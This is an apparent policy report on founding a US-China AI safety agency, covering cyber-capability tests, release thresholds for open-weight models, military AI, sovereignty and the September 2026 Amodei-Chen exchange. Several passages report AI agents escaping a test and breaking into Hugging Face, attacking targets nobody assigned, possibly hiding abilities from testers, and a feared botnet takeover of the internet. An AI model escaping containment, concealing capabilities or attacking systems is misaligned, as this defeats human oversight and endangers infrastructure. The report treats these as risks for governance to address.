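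In July, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, and the results showed why that caution was sensible. They asked models to exploit 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. K3 scored 32 percent against 24 percent for GLM-5.2, but it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The strongest models did so on 20 of the 41 flaws on average. By late September, Fasano and colleagues reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks without help, an ability that Anthropic says first appeared in Mythos Preview five months earlier. The two tests differ too much to measure progress between them, but together they suggest that half a year is a reasonable estimate of the defenders' head start.

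The gap is more serious than its length suggests because the models differ so much in price. At advertised rates, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek about seventy times for the price of one Opus run, though a weaker model may fail at the same step every time.

All these figures concern cyberattacks. AISI says they support no conclusion about other abilities, so an agency could not use them to decide how long to hold back a model that helps with pathogens.

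### Releasing a model above a danger threshold

If a joint agency agreed on a capability threshold, such as the ability to break into a defended company network unaided, it would have to act before a company published a model that exceeded it. Publication is easy to see, so the agency would not need inspectors to discover a violation, but by then the weights could not be recalled.

The agency would also have to test an open-weight model with its safeguards removed, since users will remove them. It could turn the method OpenAI used to test gpt-oss into a common standard, and Özcan and colleagues want standards with clear thresholds for open release. But a closed model just as good at hacking could pass, because its safeguards stay in place and its developer can respond to attacks. There is a sound technical reason to treat the two differently, but in practice the rule would stop Z.ai and let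 Anthropic keep selling. If the agency instead required safeguards that no one could bypass, it would probably have to stop both companies.

The simplest rule, a ban on publishing any model above the threshold, would hurt China much more than the United States. Chinese companies would lose their main way of winning foreign users, and Xi could offer poorer countries only older or weaker models. American companies would give up some future open models, which are important to the Action Plan's goals but earn the companies much less than selling access to closed ones.

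A delay would be less burdensome. The agency could require that defenders have access to a new hacking ability for twelve months before anyone publishes weights that have it. On AISI's figures, a Chinese company would reach that level after four to seven months and then have to wait another five to eight months to publish. Its model would be a year behind the best closed ones on release, which would hurt a business that depends on being nearly as good and much cheaper. But the delay would help defenders. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview first to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

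Washington could share the burden by guaranteeing that defenders in other countries, including poorer ones, would receive the closed models during the delay. Beijing would have reason to ask for this, because otherwise the rule would mainly protect those whom American companies chose to help. The June order shows that such a promise would be hard to keep. It barred foreigners from the model regardless of their purpose, and a commitment to foreign hospitals or power companies would mean little if the Commerce Department could override it in an evening.

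A rule on biology would be easier to accept. TC260's 2025 framework and the scientists who met in London both recommend filtering dangerous knowledge out of training data. A company could still publish a filtered model, and someone trying to restore the missing knowledge would first have to find it. Filtering works less well against cyberattacks, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skill as finding one to exploit.

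Beijing may make the question easier by barring foreigners from its best models for its own reasons. A release threshold would then burden Chinese companies less, since they would already be keeping those models in China. More of the burden would fall on the developing countries to which Xi has offered open AI, and neither Washington nor Beijing would have needed their consent.

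## Military AI and the mandate of a safety body

Armed forces, like anyone else, can download open-weight models. Reuters reported in November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), had adapted one of Meta's Llama models to gather and process military intelligence, although Meta's terms forbade military use. The American armed forces buy directly from developers, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A joint agency that tested the most advanced models would therefore be testing software that armies use. Washington and Beijing have agreed on very little about the military use of AI, and only some of what they have agreed is in writing.

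### What the presidents agreed in Lima and Shenzhen

When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). They also agreed to develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner", which they did not define. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, told reporters that the two countries had never made the nuclear statement before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). Dawn's *Biden, Xi agree to ‘no AI control over nuclear weapons’* reports that the official Chinese summary made the same point about nuclear weapons.

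Sullivan said that neither country was about to hand its nuclear weapons to AI, and called human control "a good place to start", according to Free Malaysia Today's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024). The United States had already made this commitment in the Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing and executing a president's decision on nuclear weapons. That promise is broader than the Lima statement, which covers only the decision itself. If an AI system misread radar data and reported incoming missiles, a president who ordered a launch in response would be acting on false information but would still have made the decision, as the Lima statement requires.

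The Shenzhen understanding of November 2026 covers more than nuclear weapons but is much less secure. It is known from an interview that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave to CNBC the day after the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives his words, and he described the agreement in three ways:

- Humans should always be involved "in any military decisions that SI makes".
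- AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".
- "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

Suppose a general orders an air campaign, and software then chooses and strikes targets for two weeks without anyone approving them. Bessent's first wording forbids this, but his last wording allows it because a human launched the operation. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each strike. If Trump accepted the broadest wording, American policy would have to change.

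The Chinese government's account does not mention military decisions, so it does not settle which version the leaders meant. The closest passage in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026) is Xi's call for AI to stay under human control. That could include weapons, but he has used the phrase about AI in general all year. Xinhua's longer Chinese text adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence" (超级智能), which makes AI sound like a trade item.

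Trump told NBC that he and Xi both favoured at least some minimal limits on the technology, but when asked what "minimal" meant, he said they had not discussed definitions, according to 張 in *特朗普：APEC之行意義重大 周五將白宮召開記者會*. 段 and colleagues published a list of officials at the meeting in Taiwan's United Daily News. It includes finance, trade and foreign policy officials from both sides but nobody from either defence ministry. TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

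The exchange probably took place, since Bessent was in the room and Xi had little reason to object to a sentence so close to his own slogan. But a diplomat who wanted to hold Beijing to that sentence could cite only an American television interview.

### Texts and votes that one or both refused

Governments have also tried to agree on military AI in larger groups. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) in 2023. That year the United States wrote a political declaration on the subject and invited other countries to endorse it. The UN General Assembly began voting on lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. None of the texts in the table is legally binding.

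| Text or vote | What it asks for | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| REAIM call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Responsible military use, in general terms | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US political declaration, 2023 | Senior oversight, testing, ability to switch systems off | Wrote it | Did not endorse |
| General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, December 2023 | A UN report on the subject | Voted for | Abstained |
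| REAIM blueprint, Seoul, September 2024 | More specific steps, including human control over nuclear use | Endorsed | Attended, did not endorse |
| REAIM declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | Human responsibility for weapons, clear chains of command, testing | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

China accepted the vaguest text and did not join the more specific ones. The nuclear passage cannot have been its only objection to the Seoul blueprint, since Xi agreed to much the same thing in Lima two months later. Beijing may have preferred to give that assurance directly to the American president than to join about sixty countries in a text Washington had already backed.

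The American position changed when Trump succeeded Biden. The United States voted for the General Assembly's 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons but against the 2025 one. In A Coruña, only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed the declaration, according to Reuters, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

China says it favours a ban on some autonomous weapons, but it defines them narrowly. A paper it submitted to UN talks in 2018 lists five features, including that the weapon cannot be stopped once it has started, kills indiscriminately and can learn to exceed human expectations. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. A drone that picks its own targets but has an off switch would fall outside the definition, so China can support a ban and still build that drone.

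### The argument for covering military AI

The most serious AI accident might well be a military one. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, they had to find their own way in. An agent that an army built for cyberattacks would start with better tools and with permission to use them against foreign networks. If it attacked the wrong target, the victim would trace the attack to a military unit, and a denial would be hard to believe. It would be odd if an agency created to prevent catastrophe could examine consumer AI models but not military agents like this one.

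Human control also offers less protection than the leaders' statements suggest. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as missile launches. Petrov had reasons to doubt the machine and a few minutes to consider them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the PLA wants AI so it can decide faster than its opponents. Without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. An officer with ten seconds to approve each recommendation would be "involved" in Bessent's sense, but would not have the time Petrov had to question the machine.

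Testing a general model once, early on, would protect both military and civilian users. The companies with Pentagon contracts, four of which also signed the White House accord on safety, train one general model and adapt it for different customers. A flaw in that model, such as a tendency to hide its abilities from testers, could reach every version, including the army's.

### Secrecy, verification and the civilian precedents

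Armed forces will resist outside testers because judging whether a planning system is dangerous requires knowing what it plans, which weapons it can reach and where it fails. Knowing where it fails would be especially valuable to a rival, and the tester might well be a Chinese official examining an American system, or the reverse. Bessent said in the CNBC interview that American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He also insisted that the rivalry would not affect the agreement on human involvement. That is plausible for a statement that nobody verifies, but less plausible for an agreement that requires inspections.

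Even willing governments would struggle to verify a rule on military AI. Cold War treaties limited missiles and bombers, which satellites could count. Photographs cannot distinguish a drone that waits for an operator's approval from one that does not, and a technician could change one into the other with a software update after an inspection. Logs might record that a person had pressed a button, but not whether the person had considered the decision, and an army could edit the logs.

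The IAEA's method of accounting for nuclear material does not work well for AI models either. Its inspectors measure how much uranium enters and leaves a plant, and missing material is a warning that someone has diverted it. A company that gives an army a copy of its model still has the model, so this kind of accounting would not reveal the transfer.

Existing rules mostly avoid these problems by leaving the military out. The IAEA does not inspect American or Chinese weapons, and each government decides which civilian nuclear sites to offer for inspection. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, and Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence". The United States signed it under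 Biden, while China took no part in the negotiations.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the important exception, because its inspectors visit military sites and both the United States and China accept this. But the convention bans chemical weapons outright, so inspectors only have to establish whether a site holds any, and a government that has given them up has little left to hide there. Neither country intends to give up military AI, so inspectors would have to judge whether an army was using it carefully enough, which is harder and far more intrusive.

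### One model in civilian and military hands

Suppose a company trains a powerful general model and sells it to banks and hospitals. A defence ministry then buys a copy. Its engineers train it further on war games and secret doctrine, install it on a closed network and connect it to data on troops and supplies. The model generates plans, including lists of targets, and officers choose among them. The table shows how much of this case existing and possible rules would cover.

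| Rule | The company's general model | The ministry's planning version |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Applies if the company sells it in the EU | Does not apply |
| Council of Europe convention | Applies in part; each country decides how to regulate companies | Does not apply |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Apply if the company offers it to the public in mainland China | Do not apply |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Applies if the company signed | Applies only as far as the company can see into the closed network |
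| Lima statement | Does not apply | Applies only if the plans concern the use of nuclear weapons |
| Shenzhen understanding, in Bessent's words | Does not apply | Requires a human role, perhaps only in major actions |
| A joint agency for civilian AI only | Applies | Does not apply |
| A joint agency that tests every frontier model before its first use | Applies | Applies to the model the ministry bought, not to its changes |
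| The IAEA statute's ban on "any military purpose", applied to AI | Applies | Forbids it |

Copying the IAEA statute's wording would be a mistake if the founders wanted either country to join, because it would ban military uses of AI that both already have. The leaders' two statements are too narrow. They cover what officers do but place no duty on the company that develops the general model, so the model could have any flaw without breaching them.

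A civilian-only agency looks like the natural compromise, but its reach would depend largely on how its founders defined "civilian". If they excluded every model that an army used, a company could escape testing by selling a copy to the defence ministry. The European Union's AI Act closes this gap by covering systems sold for both military and other purposes, as well as military systems later put to civilian use. It would still not apply to a model that a company built only for the army and sold to nobody else.

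An agency that tested every frontier model before first use, whoever the customer was, would leave a smaller gap. It would see only the general model, not the war games, doctrine or targets, so the ministry would reveal few secrets. It would miss any dangerous ability that the ministry's engineers added later. This is a serious problem for cyberattacks, because a few months of training on secret tools might make a fairly harmless model very good at breaking into computer systems. For defects that were in the model from the start, the early test would be almost as useful as a test of the finished planning system.

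A frontier model that an army trained itself would be the difficult case. Companies currently do the largest training runs, and an army that wanted to match them would need a huge data centre, which would be hard to conceal. So the agency might know that the model existed but have no right to ask about it. Both governments would probably insist on exempting military models, and as the agency's tests became more useful, the governments would be more tempted to move their most sensitive work into military programmes.

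### Separate military talks

A middle course would have an agency handle general models while the two armed forces discuss military uses with each other. Channels for those discussions already exist. In the Lima readout, the White House welcomed the resumption of talks between senior defence officials, contacts between regional commanders and meetings on safety at sea. Officers in those talks know what their systems do and can discuss some of it without a lawyer's permission.

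A useful first task for the two countries would be to work out how an AI error could start, escalate or prolong a war. Liao told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios of this, and he wants governments to "do this homework before paying a terrible price". Their navies could, for instance, work through what each would do if an unmanned vessel rammed a ship without orders, which would not require either to reveal any software. The two countries could also try to define a "major" military action, which their presidents did not do.

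Nuclear weapons might need separate talks. Trump went to Asia wanting to start three-way arms talks with China and Russia. According to 段 and colleagues, he said afterwards that Xi liked the idea of limits but that getting anyone to give up half an arsenal would be "very difficult". A rule that AI must not inform a launch decision unchecked would be easier to discuss than warhead numbers, though no easier to verify.

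The main argument for keeping military talks separate from the agency is that a dispute over Taiwan or the South China Sea could then end the talks without ending the agency's work. Past experience only partly supports this. After Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, China suspended climate talks as well as maritime talks, although climate policy was unrelated to the armed forces. An agency with a staff, a budget and other member states would be harder to suspend than a series of meetings, but separating the military talks would not be enough to protect it.

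Some incidents would not clearly belong to either a civilian or a military channel. If an army's AI agent escaped from its closed network and shut down a foreign hospital, the government responsible could use the planned civilian incident channel or call the other side's military. It would have to decide quickly, and calling the civilian line would mean admitting that the agent was a weapon.

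## China's sovereignty principle and Western alliances based on values

The founders of a joint agency would also have to decide who may join and whether members may criticise one another's laws. China and the Western democracies have settled these questions in opposite ways in their own international AI bodies. China's body is open to any willing government, and its members promise not to interfere in one another's political systems. Members of most Western bodies first declare that they share certain values, usually human rights and democracy.

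### What sovereignty means in Chinese AI diplomacy

Sovereignty is a government's right to run its own country. It implies non-interference, the principle that other states should not judge or change how that government rules. Both ideas are in Article 2 of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council is enforcing peace.

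China applied these ideas to AI in its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative. The initiative says all countries have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". Beijing uses that last phrase to insist that one-party rule does not disqualify China. The initiative also says companies that offer AI abroad should obey local law, so an American chatbot for the Chinese public would have to follow the same rules as a Chinese one. It opposes drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups to hold back other countries' AI, an objection to American chip controls and, less directly, to alliances based on values.

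China (2025) submitted this text again two years later as its contribution to a UN commission on science and technology. The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security and economic group that includes China, Russia and India, has adopted similar language. Its leaders support a central UN role in AI decisions, but only after "fully considering" members' priorities and domestic laws, according to Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization*.

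The sovereignty principle protects the CAC's content rules from outside criticism, which would narrow an agency's mandate. But the initiative also treats foreign AI that manipulates public opinion as an attack on sovereignty, and a Chinese delegate could use that to ask for a wider mandate.

### The agreement founding WAICO

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025* reports that China described the body as a "useful supplement" to the UN in which each member could develop AI to suit its own circumstances. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* reports that Ma Zhaoxu, a foreign ministry official, said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines.

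Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Thirty-eight countries have now signed, but the United States has not. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, and the foreign ministry told Xinhua that China was the first country to ratify. Klerk (2026), a Russian business site, reports that both the agreement and the Russian decree accepting it took effect on 26 November. The decree binds Russia, but it is less clear that the organisation came into legal existence that day.

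The aims are broad. Members want to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Interfax (2026), citing the Belarusian state news agency, gives a longer list of functions:

- matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it;
- building skills;
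- working out common approaches to technical standards and governance rules;
- supporting open-source AI and the UN's work on governance.

The same report lists joint risk management among the goals, along with innovation and closing the digital divide. Klerk adds coordinating national AI strategies and joint projects in research and education. The practical emphasis is on development. In November the foreign ministry said the organisation would focus on cooperating with poorer countries and building their capacity. Xi made similar promises in Shanghai. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) mentions AI cooperation centres with regional groups such as the African Union, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries.

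None of these accounts mentions a specific danger, such as weapons or loss of control. The Chinese text almost certainly uses *anquan* where Xinhua's English has "safe", and that word would apply to content security as much as to pathogens.

Xinhua's summary does not mention sovereignty by name either, but invokes the principle through the UN Charter. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) refers to the *purposes* of the Charter. These are listed in Article 1 and include encouraging respect for human rights, while sovereign equality and non-intervention are among the *principles* in Article 2. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from the RCC, a group of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities, has "principles" instead. Beijing is unlikely to read the clause as an invitation to discuss human rights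 in China, but another member could quote it.

The summaries from Xinhua and Belarus describe an organisation that coordinates and supports. They mention no power to inspect a laboratory, stop a release or punish a member, and they do not describe how members vote. Almost any voting rule would work for an organisation that only offers training and guidelines. The rule would matter if members wanted to set binding limits, because a majority of the present membership would be friendlier to Beijing than to Washington.

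Observers disagree about how the organisation relates to the UN. According to China Economic Review, Caixin describes it as an attempt to shape governance outside the UN system. Yet the Russian foreign ministry, quoted by Rambler (2026), wants the new body to treat the UN as the central forum, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Both descriptions may be accurate, since China can support debates at the UN, where it is one of 193 members, while running an organisation that is based in Shanghai and whose treaty Beijing holds.

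### Institutions built on shared values

The OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI principles in May 2019 with the support of the first Trump administration. Under the principles, developers should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. The principles also cover safety, and a 2024 revision added that people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down systems that behave in undesired ways. The principles are voluntary and open to non-members. Brazil adhered to them in 2019, seven years before it signed the WAICO agreement.

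China has never adhered to the OECD's AI principles, but it has accepted most of their wording. In June 2019 the G20, which includes China, endorsed AI principles copied largely from the OECD's, including the reference to "democratic values." The G20 text was not binding and created no body to check compliance. Beijing can evidently tolerate language about values if no one can apply it to China.

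The Council of Europe convention is stricter because it is a treaty. In the preamble, the parties hope to extend their cooperation to other states "that share the same values" (in the Romanian text, *Convenția-cadru a Consiliului Europei privind inteligența artificială și drepturile omului*, "care împărtășesc aceleași valori"). The accession clause gives this hope legal force. A country that did not help draft the convention, such as China, can join only if it is invited with the consent of every existing party. Article 5 also requires parties to seek to protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely. To accept this article in good faith, the Chinese government would have to rewrite its chatbot rules.

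Some Western bodies began with a focus on values and became more technical. France and Canada proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, whose draft declaration called for AI "grounded in human rights, inclusion, diversity". The panel became the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, and American officials justified joining it as a way to counter China. The partnership later merged with the OECD's work on AI.

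The network of AI safety institutes followed a similar course. It grew out of the statement that leaders attached to the Seoul Declaration, and first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. They ran joint tests on an open model from Meta to see whether different institutes would get the same results. In December 2025 they renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping "safety" from the title as Washington had done with its own institute. China is still not a member, although nothing in the testing depends on democracy.

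The newest American coalition, Pax Silica, hardly mentions shared political values. The State Department launched it in December 2025, and its members supply minerals, chips, energy or money for AI. They include Japan, Britain and India, but also Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, which have unelected rulers. Countries qualify if Washington trusts them as suppliers.

| Body or text | Who can join | United States | China | What it can do about a dangerous model |
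|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Any willing government | Not a member | Founder and host | Guidelines, training, cooperation on risk |
| OECD principles | OECD members and others that adhere | Adhered in 2019 | Accepted the G20 version only | Advice to governments and developers |
| Council of Europe convention | Countries that helped draft it; others by unanimous invitation | Signed in 2024 | Outside | Parties supervise companies at home and report to one another |
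| Network of institutes | Invited governments | Founding member | Outside | Joint tests and shared methods |
| Pax Silica | Countries the United States accepts as partners | Leader | Outside | Nothing; it covers supply chains |

No body in the table can send an inspector to a laboratory. That includes the Western bodies, which have no Chinese member to block such a power, so Beijing's view of sovereignty cannot be the only obstacle.

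### What each principle would do to a safety mandate

If the founders applied China's sovereignty principle strictly, an agency could not tell a member that its laws were inadequate. If its staff concluded that China's chatbot test would miss a model that gives useful advice on pathogens, Beijing could reply that testing rules are a domestic matter, adapted to national circumstances. The agency would have only the information that governments chose to give it.

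A state can use its sovereignty to accept inspection. The IAEA's statute requires the agency to act "with due observance of the sovereign rights of States", but its inspectors still visit nuclear plants under agreements that governments have signed. China has accepted chemical weapons inspectors on its territory on similar terms. China's sovereignty principle is therefore a reason to define an inspection narrowly and in advance, though a government that wants no inspection can also use it as an excuse.

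Language about values would cause trouble as soon as countries were asked to join. If the founding text committed members to democratic values, the Communist Party would have to endorse a standard it fails. Beijing might sign anyway, as it did in the G20, but then the words would mean little. If it refused, the agency would have no authority over the Chinese laboratories that produce many of the world's strongest open-weight models. A human rights clause would also widen the agency's scope beyond preventing catastrophes, since members could bring it complaints about surveillance, policing or biased hiring software.

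### The best case for each

The strongest argument for the Chinese principle is that dangerous AI can come from any country, democratic or not. A pathogen designed with a model in an authoritarian country could infect people everywhere, so an agency that admits only like-minded governments protects its members badly. China also argues that the current arrangements are unfair. A commentary in the Economic Daily (2026), a state newspaper, says that AI governance is fragmented and that developing countries are seriously under-represented in it. According to KBC (2026), Kenya's public broadcaster, Guterres made the same point in Shanghai when he said that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Ethiopia and Laos had no part in writing the OECD principles, and neither would have much influence over a group of ten safety institutes.

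The argument for alliances based on values is stronger than its critics allow, because political freedom directly affects safety. A safety agency needs to hear about accidents, and governments that punish people for reporting bad news hear about them late. The Soviet Union announced the April 1986 Chernobyl explosion two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues about a new virus. If a Chinese engineer noticed that a model was hiding its abilities, and the company and the regulator wanted to keep this quiet, the engineer would have no free press to turn to. People who want democracies to keep their lead in AI, as Amodei does, draw a larger conclusion from such cases.

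However, a country that is open at home may not be open abroad, as CAISI's delayed and halted publications show. The values argument is a strong reason to protect people who report dangers, but a much weaker reason to exclude the governments that protect them least, because an agency would learn even less about countries outside it.

### Washington's own appeal to sovereignty

The contrast between the two camps has become less clear because the Trump administration now also makes the sovereignty argument. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert central control over AI, and he praised the independence and sovereignty of nations. Trump made the same argument more crudely at the APEC summit a year later, when he attacked "globalist regulation". In January 2026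 he ordered the government to leave 66 international bodies, including the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes human rights on the internet.

American officials still talk about values. The 2025 Action Plan tells them to promote approaches to AI governance that reflect American values and counter authoritarian influence. But these values are mainly free speech and free enterprise, and the plan's criticism of international bodies that favour burdensome rules is as much about Europeans as about China.

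Both governments invoke sovereignty, but they want different things from it. Beijing objects to being judged but is otherwise comfortable with international organisations, preferably large ones in which poorer countries have votes. Washington objects to the organisations themselves. A clause on respect for sovereignty would please both delegations without settling their disagreement, because the Chinese would expect an agency to be created and many of the Americans would see the clause as a reason not to create one.

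### Could an agency leave both political systems alone?

The United States and China could cooperate on particular subjects without first agreeing on broad principles. The *AIxGeo Moving Beyond Competition Report* (2026), from Cambridge's Bennett School, recommends this as a way to build trust through practical results. Its examples are food security, education, health, environmental monitoring and cybersecurity. Only cybersecurity is closely related to catastrophic risk, and successful cooperation on crop forecasts would give diplomats little evidence of whether either country would open its AI laboratories to inspectors.

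Harm that crosses borders is a better starting point, because sovereignty gives each state duties as well as rights. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which arose after mines in Albanian waters damaged British warships, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let its territory be used against the rights of others. By that reasoning, an AI agent that leaves a laboratory in California and breaks into a hospital in Chengdu is no longer America's internal affair, and the same holds in reverse.

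Governments applied this idea five months after Chernobyl, when they adopted a convention that requires a state to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that may spread significant radiation across a border. The Soviet Union, the United States and China all joined. The duty depends on where the radiation goes, so states didn't have to agree on a political system first. But the convention gives no right to inspect a reactor before an accident, whereas a safety agency would have to examine a model before its developer published the weights.

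An agency could go further and still avoid most political judgments if its founders listed the dangers it would cover and admitted countries with advanced laboratories, whatever their form of government. Testing whether a model helps someone make a nerve agent requires no judgment of the American or Chinese political system. Inspection methods would be harder to agree on. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention may interview staff at a site, but only with representatives of the inspected state present. That is tolerable when the main evidence is physical, such as the contents of a storage tank. When the evidence is an engineer's suspicion about a model's behaviour, Western governments that favour alliances based on values have good reason to want private interviews and protection for the engineer afterwards. Beijing would probably call that interference.

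User records would cause a similar dispute. To trace someone who had used several chatbots to plan an attack, the agency might ask companies for conversation logs. In China the request would pass through a regulator that also looks for political dissent, and European members would want a human rights safeguard before they shared anything in return. The founders could avoid this dispute by limiting the agency to testing models, which doesn't require users' private conversations.

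The choice of institution would still matter, because Washington will not place a safety agency inside a Shanghai-based organisation whose members include Iran and Cuba, and Beijing would have no reason to join the institutes' network under rules that ten other governments wrote. A new body with a short treaty would avoid both problems, but American officials would have to accept that it was not the kind of global governance Kratsios had rejected.

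## Why each side suspects the other's safety arguments

Even a short treaty needs negotiators who believe some of what the other side says about the dangers of AI. In September 2026, less than two weeks before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, an American executive and a Chinese minister published warnings about AI within a day of each other. The warnings had much in common, but the argument that followed was mostly about motives.

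### The exchange of September 2026

On 12 September, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. His reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had given them. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

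Amodei proposed that each leading company give outside evaluators roughly an employee's access, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, but he did not ask anyone to stop training models. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible".

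Amodei wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China", but also that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world". His reasons, quoted by Bauschard (2026) in *The Race to What?*, were that Chinese projects would run risks that American companies were carefully preventing, and that if those projects avoided an accident, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. Amodei therefore wanted democracies to slow down by no more than their lead over China. To protect that lead, he asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centres abroad, according to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

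The state-run Global Times said on Sunday that the essay was "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called it a "Cold War playbook". On Monday the foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China*, an Associated Press report in the Korea Times, quotes both. According to Stan, the commerce ministry saw "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the ministry treated a personal blog post as White House policy. In fact, Trump called efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that same Monday.

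At least one commentator, Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, attributes the "Cold War playbook" line to Xi, but it came from a newspaper editorial.

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published his own article on Sunday in a magazine managed by the CAC. He did not mention Amodei, and Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) found no sign of coordinated timing. Chen warned that adversaries could use AI to "directly threaten China's political security, institutional security and ideological security", mainly through deepfakes, bots and fabricated rumours. He also wrote that certain nations and organisations could now "rapidly discover vulnerabilities at scale", putting China's critical infrastructure at risk.

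Amodei and Chen both think that AI can find and exploit software flaws on a scale that endangers essential services. Both also think the technology is moving faster than the means of controlling it. Amodei wants time for safeguards to catch up, and China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants a comprehensive system for preventing and controlling risks to be set up swiftly. Neither wants to stop development. In the opening of his article, translated in Cowhig's *2026* (2026), Chen calls innovation "the primary driving force" and security "the baseline requirement".

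Amodei and Chen differ most over loss of control. Amodei worries that AI will act against everyone's wishes, whereas Chen worries mostly about people using it against the Party and the state. The third edition of TC260's framework, which came out the next day, is closer to Amodei on this point than Chen's article is. Each man also sees the other's country as the most likely source of danger.

### What Beijing suspects

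The Chinese critics mainly accuse Amodei of wanting cooperation and containment at once. Telecoms commentator Xiang Ligang makes this case in People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a reprinted Global Times report. Amodei had written that his measures would slow China enough to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute puts Beijing's question more neutrally in the Korea Times report, asking "what exactly does that cooperation look like" if Washington wants China's help on safety while restricting its access to computing power.

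Amodei's position is more consistent than his critics allow, but its reasoning explains why Beijing dislikes it. He thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the danger. Brookings estimates that Chinese models are several months or more behind American ones. If American companies may slow down only by the length of their lead, several months is too little, so the lead has to grow first. Anthropic argued earlier in 2026 that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping evasion of chip controls and the copying of models, and that this would also help engage Chinese experts on safety. On this reasoning, chip controls make the slowdown possible, but China would bear most of the burden and enter any talks from a weaker position.

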